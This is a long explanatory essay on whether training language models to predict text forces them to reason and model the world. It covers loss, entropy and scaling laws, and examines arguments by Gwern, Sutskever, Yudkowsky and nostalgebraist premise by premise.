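# Whether predicting the hardest parts of text forces language models to reason and to model the world

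## How language models are trained and how their errors are measured

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text. Given a stretch of writing, it calculates how probable each possible continuation is, and by doing this repeatedly it produces answers, essays and computer code. Researchers disagree about how training a program to predict text could enable it to answer questions and solve mathematical problems. One argument is that once a model has learned the easy statistical patterns, it can remove its remaining errors only by reasoning and by modelling the world that the text describes.

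### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but other languages use more tokens per word. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) put the typical vocabulary size at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens.

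At each step the model takes in the text so far, known as the context, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model is given the context "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while words such as "of" get very little. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. The model answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is a probable word after that.

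The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The parameters start with arbitrary values, so the model's first predictions are useless. The training program then goes through the text. At each position, it checks what probability the model gave to the actual next token, calculates how to change each parameter slightly to raise that probability, and makes those changes. This procedure is called gradient descent. The only training signal is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and nobody supplies grammar rules or a list of facts.

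### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

The penalty for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

loss = −log₂ (probability of the actual token)

Suppose the actual word is "fish" and the model gave it a probability of 1/8. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the loss is 3 bits. A probability of 1/2 would give a loss of 1 bit, and complete certainty a loss of zero. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce large losses. A probability of 1/1,024, for example, gives a loss of 10 bits. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, or prediction error. Some researchers use natural logarithms and report the result in nats; 3 bits is about 2.08 nats.

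Researchers measure this average on text kept out of the training data, because a program that had only stored its training text would otherwise seem to predict very well. For large models, the average usually differs little between new text and training text. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that the training collection is often so big that the model is trained on each passage only once or a few times, and that by the end of training its loss on new text from the same source almost equals its loss on the training text.

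Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits per token gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, caution that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions per page. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters allows models with different vocabularies to be compared. If "fish" with the space before it is one token with a loss of 3 bits, that loss is spread over five characters, or 0.6 bits per character. Many papers report bits per byte instead, which is nearly the same for ordinary English because almost every character takes up one byte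 of storage.

An average like this doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed. The mathematician Claude Shannon devised a game in which a player guesses a text letter by letter and is told the right letter after each mistake. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a transcript in which the player guesses wrong mostly at the beginnings of words and where many continuations would fit. The rest of a word is often easy to guess. Much of a model's loss can likewise come from a small share of the tokens, and arguments about the hardest parts of text depend on this.

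### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Some of this error is unavoidable. Kong and colleagues give the example "Yesterday, the weather was", after which both "nice" and "bad" are reasonable. Even a predictor with a perfect command of English could not determine which one the writer chose. At best, it could assign each word a probability equal to how often writers use it in that position. The average loss of this ideal predictor is the entropy of the text, also called the entropy floor because no predictor can have a lower loss on average.

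Jurafsky and Martin use an example from an older information theory textbook that shows how the lowest possible average loss relates to the loss of an imperfect predictor. In each race, a gambler bets on one of eight horses, choosing the first 1/2 of the time, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, the fourth 1/16, and each of the last four 1/64. Someone who predicts the gambler's choice using these probabilities has an average loss of 2 bits, which is the entropy. Someone who gives every horse a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits whichever horse the gambler picks, and could reduce that average by at most 1 bit.

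The extra bit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. With *p* for the true distribution and *q* for the model's, the general rule is:

average loss = entropy of *p* + divergence of *q* from *p*

Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy and the divergence because, for any single token, −log *q* equals −log *p* plus log(*p*/*q*). Averaged over the tokens that actually occur, the first term gives the entropy and the second gives the divergence. The entropy does not contain *q*, so changing the model cannot change it. The divergence depends on the model, is never negative, and is zero only when the model's distribution *q* matches the true distribution *p*. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states as a formal proposition that the model with the lowest possible cross-entropy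 reproduces the true distribution of next words.

The loss alone does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. Arora and Goyal use a well-known sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers are certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of 1 bit, all of it divergence. If writers followed "the weather was" only with "nice" or "bad", and equally often, a perfect model would also have a loss of 1 bit there, all of it entropy. More learning could reduce the loss only in the first case. Arora and Goyal observe that telling such cases apart takes information about human readers that the text does not contain.

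Every model's average loss is at or above the entropy of the text, so the lowest loss that any model has reached is an upper bound on that entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses this method and gets about 0.71 bits per byte for the texts it uses. How close that is to the real entropy is uncertain, because we don't know how close the best model is to perfect. The idea of a single true distribution is also an idealisation. The standard mathematics assumes a source whose statistics stay the same over time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that natural language is not such a source, so any entropy computed for it is an approximation.

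### Counting words: the n-gram model

The simplest language models only count sequences of words. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from how often each word followed the previous *n* − 1 words in the training text. For example, in 9,332 queries to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times. A two-word (bigram) model trained on these queries therefore gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i", although no part of the program represents a person or a restaurant.

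Such a model uses only what the debate calls surface statistics, which are regularities among words and characters that a program can exploit without representing what the text is about. Even so, in the restaurant queries "chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "english" does, so the table of counts partly reflects what people in Berkeley like to eat. A predictor's output can thus reflect a fact about the world even when the predictor has no machinery for thinking about it, and this also makes far larger models difficult to interpret.

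Jurafsky and Martin trained three counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The last column here gives the models' perplexities converted into bits.

| Model | Preceding words used | Perplexity | Loss in bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 962 | 9.9 |
| Bigram | 1 | 170 | 7.4 |
| Trigram | 2 | 109 | 6.8 |

The first word of context reduces the prediction error by 2.5 bits, and the second by only about 0.6. Longer contexts would help further if there were enough examples of each sequence to count, but examples become scarce very quickly as sequences get longer. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words drawn from a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows some 844 million different pairs and about 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four. A model trained on four-word sequences from Shakespeare has seen only six continuations of "It cannot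 be". With so few options, it starts to copy the text, and one of the sentences it generates comes directly from *King John*. Larger collections of text reduce this problem but don't remove it. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion sequences of three, more than the number of tokens in Llama's training data, although most of those sequences are nonsense.

Engineers handle sequences missing from the training text by falling back on shorter ones or by reserving some probability for them. But counts for one phrase still don't help with another phrase that means the same thing. Short contexts also limit prediction, even with unlimited data. Kong and colleagues imagine a passage about friends who meet in a bar and then "ordered a". A model that can use the mention of the bar will
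find "beer" or "cocktail" likely, while a model that sees only the last few words must also give some probability to "three-course menu". *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) describes the general case, in which even the best possible predictor with a limited context has an excess loss equal to the difference between the entropy of the next word given the short context and its entropy given the whole text. To get below that level, a model has to use earlier text, which counting does poorly.

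### Transformers and the stages of training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so what the model learns about one phrase can carry over to another. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from the lists of earlier tokens, using weights that depend on the lists' contents. This means a word thousands of tokens back can still affect the prediction.

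This training on running text is called pretraining, and it is the first and largest stage. A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not necessarily do what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model from OpenAI that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about gravity. That response would be a plausible continuation of a list of exercises.

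Developers correct this in post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor into an assistant. They first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the response count towards the loss. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole responses and the training program makes rewarded responses more probable. The reward may reflect which of two responses people preferred, or may come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

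Many models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Each step becomes part of the context, so later predictions can build on it. Developers first obtained these chains by putting worked examples in the prompt, but current models produce them by default because they were trained to do so with reinforcement learning. A finished assistant's ability to reason may therefore not come from pretraining alone.

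### What a lower loss requires

According to Jurafsky and Martin, models acquire knowledge of language, concepts and the world simply by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. One of their examples is the sentence "The square root of 4 is", where the missing word is "2". Zhu (2026) is more cautious in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writing that a model may pick up some implicit representation of the world because text is full of descriptions of events and their consequences. Zhu adds that nobody designed next-token prediction to teach a model how the world changes.

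In the square root example, a model can give "2" a high probability because it has stored a common phrase or because it has some way of working out square roots, and the loss on that sentence is the same either way. The two methods would give different predictions for a rarer number, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text and does not show how the model arrived at any of its predictions. Arora and Goyal, who expect lower loss to bring greater skill, mention that two models with the same cross-entropy can still differ somewhat in how well they perform on language tasks. Pretraining rewards only lower loss, and it is an open question what a model must contain to achieve it.

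## The argument from hard cases, premise by premise

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives an early and detailed answer to that question. The essay is about GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token of internet text, yet it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams when a user put a few worked examples in the prompt. Gwern, an independent writer, called his explanation of these abilities the pretraining thesis.

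### What remains after the easy patterns

Gwern starts from the premise that people's writing relies on logic, causality, history and the persistence of objects, even when it mentions none of them. A model has to learn all of them to predict the writing as well as possible. It learns them late, because other patterns are easier to learn and reduce the loss faster.

In Gwern's account, a model that predicts one character at a time first learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes along every five characters or so. Next it learns which strings are words, so it can often complete a word from its first half. Then it learns which words occur together. Nautical terms cluster in sea stories, for example, and "Washington" is likely to appear somewhere near "Jefferson". After that it learns to use word order and begins to write sentences like "Jefferson was President after Washington",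 although it sometimes swaps the names. He thinks n-gram models fall behind at about this stage, because they can store longer and longer pieces of the training text but can't learn to close brackets and quotation marks reliably.

The remaining mistakes are rare, and each adds very little to the average loss. Gwern gives the example of a sentence that begins "Janelle ate some ice cream, because". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random will sometimes write "he", a mistake no human reader would miss, yet the two versions differ by a single letter. Other mistakes take more knowledge to avoid, such as having a character alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, having ice cream melt in the freezer, or losing track of who wants what in a scene where a dozen dinner guests scheme against each other. Gwern summarises his view as "The last bits are deepest", meaning that the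 final small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

He compares this with human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs. People differ mainly in how they handle rare choices, and one bad decision among the millions in a lifetime can put someone in prison. A small average improvement can therefore make a large difference. This is a good reason to care about rare errors, but it doesn't show that training will remove them. Gradient descent responds to how much an error adds to the loss, which may have little to do with how much the error matters to a reader.

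Gwern also suggests why training would favour general procedures over stored examples. He pictures a large network as many smaller sub-models that compete to predict the data. Sub-models that store examples do well at first because they are quick to learn. He estimates that a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a sub-model that stored every sum in the training text would become too large to compete. He argues that eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly "just is arithmetic".

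He presents this as a suggestion on a question researchers still debate, and he limits it to problems that are neither very common nor very rare. A model can learn a separate routine for a very common kind of problem, while a very rare kind may have too few examples for the model to do anything except memorise the answers. The problems in between, which resemble others without being too similar to them, encourage generalisation.

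### Sutskever's detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave a shorter version of the argument in several interviews. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), he describes a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. He argues that a system that can predict the name must have understood something significant about the novel. He used the example again in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that GPT-4 predicts the next word more accurately than the earlier ChatGPT model, and that the more accurately a network predicts, the better it understands text.

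The example works well because almost any character's name could follow "that person's name is", and the clues are spread over hundreds of pages. Still, a model could do better than chance without working out the crime. It could recall the answer if its training text included a review that gave away the ending. It could also use the conventions of detective fiction, in which the first person the police suspect is seldom guilty. Sutskever said in 2022 that a very good system might narrow the name down to two or three choices, and a reader who knew only the conventions could sometimes do as well. A stricter test would give the model two versions of an unpublished novel, with the clues in the second changed to point to someone else, and check whether its prediction changed too.

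Sutskever also argued more generally to Huang that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network which compresses text well learns some representation of the process that produced it. NVIDIA's account of the conversation, *AI Opener* (2023), reports the same remark. Better prediction allows better compression, because a program can use a model's predictions to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on that text. Sutskever went further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. Since people write the text, that reality includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He thought a good enough predictor might work out how a person wiser than any of the writers would behave.

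In the conversation with Huang, he gave two pieces of evidence. The first was a small network that OpenAI trained, before it built the first GPT model, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single unit in the network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The second was that models trained only on text can rank red as more similar to orange than to blue. Both examples show that facts about the world can reach a model through text, but neither requires much reasoning. A program that only recorded which colour words occur in similar contexts might rank the colours correctly, just as the bigram counts from Berkeley reflected what people there liked to eat.

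Sutskever acknowledged weak points in the argument. He told Clearer Thinking that it was an "intuitive argument" and that understanding is a nebulous concept. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he said that OpenAI optimises prediction because prediction error is easy to measure and reduce, while it is hard to say what it means for a network to understand something. Prediction error is then a substitute for understanding, and a reliable one only if reducing it produces understanding, which is the point in dispute. He also told Huang that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet at the level of some of its other abilities, and told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning unless they could "think out loud" by writing out the steps.

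### The four premises and the conclusion

Gwern's and Sutskever's versions can share one outline, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of what people write depends on facts about the world and on reasoning.
2. After a model has learned the easy patterns, avoidable prediction error remains in the places where those facts and that reasoning matter.
3. Training keeps reducing the error in those places.
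4. Memorised cases and surface rules cannot reduce it there.
5. Therefore the trained model reasons and models the world.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. In Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, for example, a reader needs to know something about protests to tell who feared violence. But a text can depend on a fact without giving readers enough information to recover it. Text leaves out information about the world, and two different situations can lead people to write the same words. Sutskever answers that information about the world leaks into text slowly, so a model can learn from trillions of words what a person would learn by looking. He calls this an "exchange rate" between text and other sources. That may be right for colours, which people mention constantly, but it is less convincing for things people rarely write down.

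Premise 2 combines two claims. The first is that the model's loss is still above the entropy floor, so some of its error, the residual, is avoidable. The second is that the residual is concentrated where reasoning and knowledge of the world would help. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that most of the residual comes from names, dates, quotations and other details that a model can learn to predict by storing them. Gwern himself worries that a model might keep absorbing facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". Whether it would depends on how much error each kind of text accounts for, which the argument alone cannot settle.

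Premise 3 is about what happens during actual training, and it holds only if the error falls on the hard parts of text. A falling average loss does not show this, because the average can fall while the model improves only on easy or factual text. Gradient descent only makes small improvements to the current model, so it is not guaranteed to find the best solution the network could represent.

Most disagreement is about premise 4, which as worded is too weak to support the conclusion. Heuristics lie between surface rules and reasoning, so ruling out memorised cases and surface rules does not show that a model reasons. For example, in 47 × 83, the last digits, 7 and 3, multiply to 21, so the answer must end in 1. Rounding gives 50 × 80, so the answer must be near 4,000. A model that had learned only these two rules would give high probability to several digits of 3,901 and would have a lower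 loss than a model that guessed. Both rules work for numbers the model has never seen, so it would not have memorised the answer, but it still couldn't multiply.

For the argument to be valid, premise 4 must be that only reasoning and modelling the world can reduce the error on the hard parts of text. The conclusion then follows only to the extent that the error has fallen. A model that has removed a tenth of the error might reason about some subjects and rely on heuristics for the rest.

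### Turning the argument on the critics

Gwern has a shorter argument for people who doubt that neural networks can reason. Critics often say that tasks like driving and using language have a long tail, made up of very many situations that are each rare but together common, and that only true generalisation and reasoning can deal with it. Gwern takes them at their word:

- Only a system that generalises and reasons can solve the long tail.
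- This model solves the long tail.
- Therefore this model generalises and reasons.

The argument is valid, since the conclusion must be true if both premises are. It doesn't rely on any theory about loss or training, so it would apply equally to a system built in an entirely different way. But there are reasonable grounds for rejecting either premise.

People have often been wrong about what a task requires. In the Clearer Thinking interview, the host, Spencer Greenberg, recalls that people used to say a computer that could do certain tasks could do anything a human can, and that computers then did those tasks without becoming generally intelligent. Sutskever agrees and mentions chess. A critic could likewise admit to having overestimated how much reasoning the long tail takes. That position is consistent, but a critic who takes it can no longer use the long tail as evidence that models without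 reasoning are bound to fail.

A critic can instead deny that any model has solved the long tail. A model may have handled only the rare cases that someone tested, or only those that resemble its training text. Sutskever himself told Patel in 2023 that language models might be in a similar position to Tesla's self-driving cars, which looked as if they could do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability.

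The argument depends heavily on what "solve" means. It is plausible that only a system that reasons could solve every rare case, since no list of special rules would cover them all. It is also plausible that a particular model solves most of the rare cases people give it. Gwern's conclusion does not follow from these two claims, because the first is about solving all rare cases and the second is about solving some of them. Someone would have to show that partial success at a specified level also requires reasoning.

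### Ideal predictors and superhuman prediction

Gwern makes his strongest claims about ideal prediction, for which he says "nothing less than true understanding will suffice". He asks how anyone could say that a model doesn't understand if it could predict the next character of every text as well as a person can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting human writing can require abilities that its writers lack. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) responds to the idea that a model trained on human writing can never become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Someone writing the list might multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model reading the list sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors to predict what follows. An ordinary computer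 can easily multiply even very large primes, but nobody knows a practical way for it to find the factors from the product.

In Yudkowsky's other examples, which are less artificial, predicting the text is harder than producing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment turned out, which even the scientists may have been unable to predict. Writers spend hours or days revising a passage, while a model has only a fixed number of layers in which to calculate each token. People make mistakes in their writing without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person is about to make.

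The list of primes also shows that "avoidable" is ambiguous. Once the text has given the product, only one pair of primes fits, so if the list always puts the smaller prime first, the entropy of the next number is zero. By the definition of the entropy floor, all of a model's error on that number is avoidable. But if the primes are large enough, no model that anyone knows how to build could avoid it. Premise 2 can therefore be true of residual error that training will never remove in practice.

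Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPT models are trained on is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, accepts that the task does not stop at human-level intelligence but objects that Yudkowsky is comparing perfect performance at one task with ordinary human performance at another. Kulveit argues that human brains try to predict the signals from their senses, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, whose brain needed a working model of high-energy physics to predict what would appear on the screen. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison, describing the brain's constant prediction of its next sensation as a close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction.

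Kulveit's main argument is that brains and language models both have to divide limited computation among many predictions, and would waste it by trying to predict someone's random errors. We therefore can't infer much about what a system will learn from what would reduce its loss. Some people try to predict lottery numbers and would gain a lot by succeeding, but nobody concludes that human brains can do it. Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds*, a separate paper, applies a theory of the brain as a predictor to language models and finds that they mostly fit it, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results.

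Another reply to Yudkowsky's post describes a game of rock paper scissors in which players see an encrypted version of their opponent's next move. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than the most difficult problems in mathematics. A program trained on it would probably learn to play at random and win a third of the time. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to reject the claim that imitating humans limits a model to human ability. Read that way, his argument succeeds, because the training task would still reward further improvement in a model as capable as a human. But the argument gives no reason to think that training will get a model that far.

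The argument needs premises 3 and 4 to hold for the same model, but premise 3 is easier to defend for an ideal predictor and premise 4 for a real one. An ideal predictor has no avoidable error, so premise 3 is no obstacle. But with unlimited storage it could keep a table of the right probabilities for every possible context, and premise 4 would fail. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and contexts of just 100 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁴⁸ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real models need something more compact, which is why Gwern's argument against memorisation applies to them. But they also stop improving somewhere above the entropy floor, which makes premise 3 uncertain.

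### From the ideal predictor to models people can build

Gwern was aware of this problem. He describes the pretraining thesis as "logically impeccable" but says it had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that could solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Predicting text might be similarly impractical. The effects of logical reasoning might be so faint among other patterns in text that learning them would take more text than exists. Current models might also be far too small, or have a design that cannot represent abstract ideas.

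GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. It was a much larger version of an existing design, and it had gained abilities that GPT-2 lacked, while its loss kept falling about as fast as earlier measurements had predicted. His confidence therefore depends on this observation as much as on the argument. He acknowledges that he knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and that he had no idea what a further reduction would bring.

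The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist put the disagreement more precisely. His *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) sets out the enthusiasts' case in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by using more computing power and data.
2. The loss might continue to fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that understood every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
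4. Lowering the loss makes models more intelligent fast enough to matter.

He accepts the first three steps. To illustrate the third, he asks whether the reader could write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, or play every part in a discussion among the world's leading economists. Anyone who can't is failing to predict some of the text that a perfect model would predict. He has doubts about the fourth step. If a model became noticeably more intelligent with ten times more computing power, developers could soon build it. If it took 10¹⁰⁰ times more, the first three steps could all be true and make no practical difference. The abilities people care about might also depend on a final reduction in loss too small for researchers to distinguish from measurement noise.

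This objection is more specific than the claim that language models only use statistics. Someone making it accepts that an ideal predictor would be intelligent but questions how much intelligence each achievable reduction in loss provides. According to nostalgebraist, enthusiasts answered it almost entirely by claiming that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and he thought the evidence for this was poor. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting solved examples in the prompt, so a larger model could score better just because it was better at guessing what the tester wanted. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. He wrote that either the prompts were hiding much of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little.

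Nostalgebraist also disagreed with Gwern about how abilities develop. Gwern expected that training might suddenly move a model from memorizing sums to doing arithmetic. Nostalgebraist argued that the loss function pushes a growing model to improve at whatever it does worst, so every skill improves gradually and few appear suddenly. The one exception he knew of was arithmetic in GPT-3, which is Gwern's main example.

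By the time nostalgebraist published the post in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed it. He had written it that July, and he added notes to correct parts of it. In one note, he wrote that he had overlooked a method, published in March 2021, for adapting GPT models to specific tasks so that they perform as well as BERT models of similar size. In another, he discussed preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The results included two tasks where performance rose smoothly with model size and two where it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

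In the post, nostalgebraist also predicted that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with text but remain weak at abstract reasoning, and they would not be intelligent in any way that GPT-2 was not. Later models have proved this forecast wrong, and mathematics was an early sign. In his 2023 conversation with Huang, Sutskever said GPT-4 was far better than its predecessors at solving mathematical problems and could carry out long derivations. But nostalgebraist was writing about scaling up text prediction, and developers have since changed the training as well. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post noted that they now used artificially generated data and reinforcement learning, and called the question of what a model could learn from predicting human text alone "academic in 2024". The failure of the forecast therefore does not establish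 the fourth step, because some of the improvement may have come from these changes.

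## The residual: how much prediction error the hard cases account for

The doubt nostalgebraist raised is about quantities, and so are premises 2 and 3, on what error remains after the easy patterns and whether training keeps reducing it. All three are easier to judge if we know roughly how large these errors are.

### Gwern's estimates in bits per character

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern gives a rough loss for each stage of learning.

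| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every byte is equally likely | 8 |
| How common letters and spaces are | about 5 |
| Which words exist, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words occur together | a little under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to make sense | about 2 |
| Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

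He puts a human predictor's loss at about 0.7 bits. On these figures, a model has covered four fifths of the distance from random guessing to human level by the time its sentences make sense. Starting from random bytes exaggerates this a little, because a byte can take 256 values and a model needs hardly any text to learn that English uses only a fraction of them. If the starting point were instead a random choice among 26 letters and a space, the loss would start at 4.75 bits, and the model would have covered about two thirds of the distance by the same stage.

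Gwern's example sentence, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", shows how small the later gains are. A model that always picks "she" avoids the 1 bit of loss that a model choosing randomly between "he" and "she" incurs on the pronoun. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that saves about 0.014 bits per character, which agrees with Gwern's figure of just under 0.02. Most sentences contain no such choice, so the effect on a whole text is smaller. With one such pronoun in every 1,000 characters, getting them all right would lower the loss by 0.001 bits per character. Gwern estimates that errors like a dead character coming back to life account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

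Surface statistics can also reduce prediction error further than his account suggests. He thinks n-gram models start to fall behind at about 2 bits, but gives no measurements. He also quotes a 2011 paper in which Collobert and colleagues say that Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 bits per character in 1996 using n-grams of varying length. Collobert and colleagues asked whether a program could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the 0.2 bits that they thought separated such models from people. The texts differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Still, if a program that counts character sequences can reach 1.46 bits, a loss of about 1.5 bits is poor evidence that a model understands grammar, and even poorer evidence that it reasons.

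### A skill needed once in a million characters

Suppose a model needs some skill, perhaps a step in a specialised kind of proof, once every million characters, and the skill saves 3 bits each time. Learning the skill lowers the average loss by 0.000003 bits per character, about 4,600 times less than the pronoun does in Janelle's sentence. A test set of ten million characters would contain about ten uses of it. Researchers who looked only at the average loss would have almost no chance of noticing whether the model had learned it.

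The training program, however, calculates a correction for every token rather than working from that average. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built in 2022, learned from batches of 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later. At roughly four characters per token, each early batch would contain about six uses of the skill, and the full training set of 1.4 trillion tokens would contain 5.6 million. A 3-bit error on one of these tokens produces about as strong a correction as a 3-bit error on any other. But the program averages that correction with those for all the other tokens in the batch, most of which change the parameters in unrelated ways. If the corrections for the rare skill change the parameters in similar ways, they add up over many batches while the unrelated ones tend to cancel out. The skill's corrections may never add up to much if the model represents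 every use of it differently.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses a simple condition for when a model can learn a skill:

training tokens ≥ *T* / *p*

Here *p* is the fraction of tokens that require the skill, and *T* is the number of those tokens that the model needs to see. A skill needed once in a million characters is needed about once in 250,000 tokens. If *T* is 10,000, the model needs 2.5 billion tokens of training text, less than a five-hundredth of Chinchilla's training set. If *T* is 100 million, it needs 25 trillion, more than the 15 trillion that Llama 3.1 was trained on. Rarity alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a skill. But the condition doesn't specify *T*, which could be very large for a skill that appears in many different forms.

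### The scaling law and its floor

DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test a formula for how loss depends on the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

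N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. They chose the five constants that brought the formula's predictions closest to the measured losses.

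*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same equation to C4, a large collection of web pages, with α and β set equal. It finds E = 1.87 nats per token, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. The table below shows the formula's predictions for three model sizes. The last row uses the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above E, in nats per token | Share of the total loss |
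|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.70 | 27% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.16 | 8% |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 0.08 | 4% |

For a model the size of Chinchilla, the residual is 0.16 nats per token, or about 0.06 bits per character. That is roughly the error from guessing four pronouns at random in every sentence as long as Janelle's. It includes all of the model's avoidable error, including error from facts it never learned and reasoning it cannot do.

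The formula also partly answers nostalgebraist's question about how much computing power is needed. Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D. Ten times as much, split evenly between a larger model and more text, reduces the loss above E by a third, and halving it takes about 50 times the original amount. That is a large increase, but far smaller than his example of 10¹⁰⁰. However, the formula does not show which abilities come with the lower loss.

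These figures depend heavily on E, which nobody has measured. It is estimated by extrapolating a curve to an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. If the true floor were 0.1 nats lower than the C4 estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model's residual would be 0.26 nats instead of 0.16, and the 405-billion-parameter model's would more than double. The formula may also have the wrong form. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests it by fitting it to smaller training runs and predicting the losses of larger ones. The predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens, and estimating E requires extrapolating across an infinite gap.

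The fitted E also includes any error that larger transformers and more text don't reduce, which limits its use in the argument about reasoning. If transformers of any size were unable to learn some kind of reasoning, the resulting error would be avoidable by the usual definition, but the fit would still include it in E. A small gap between a model's loss and E therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nearly everything the text could teach it.

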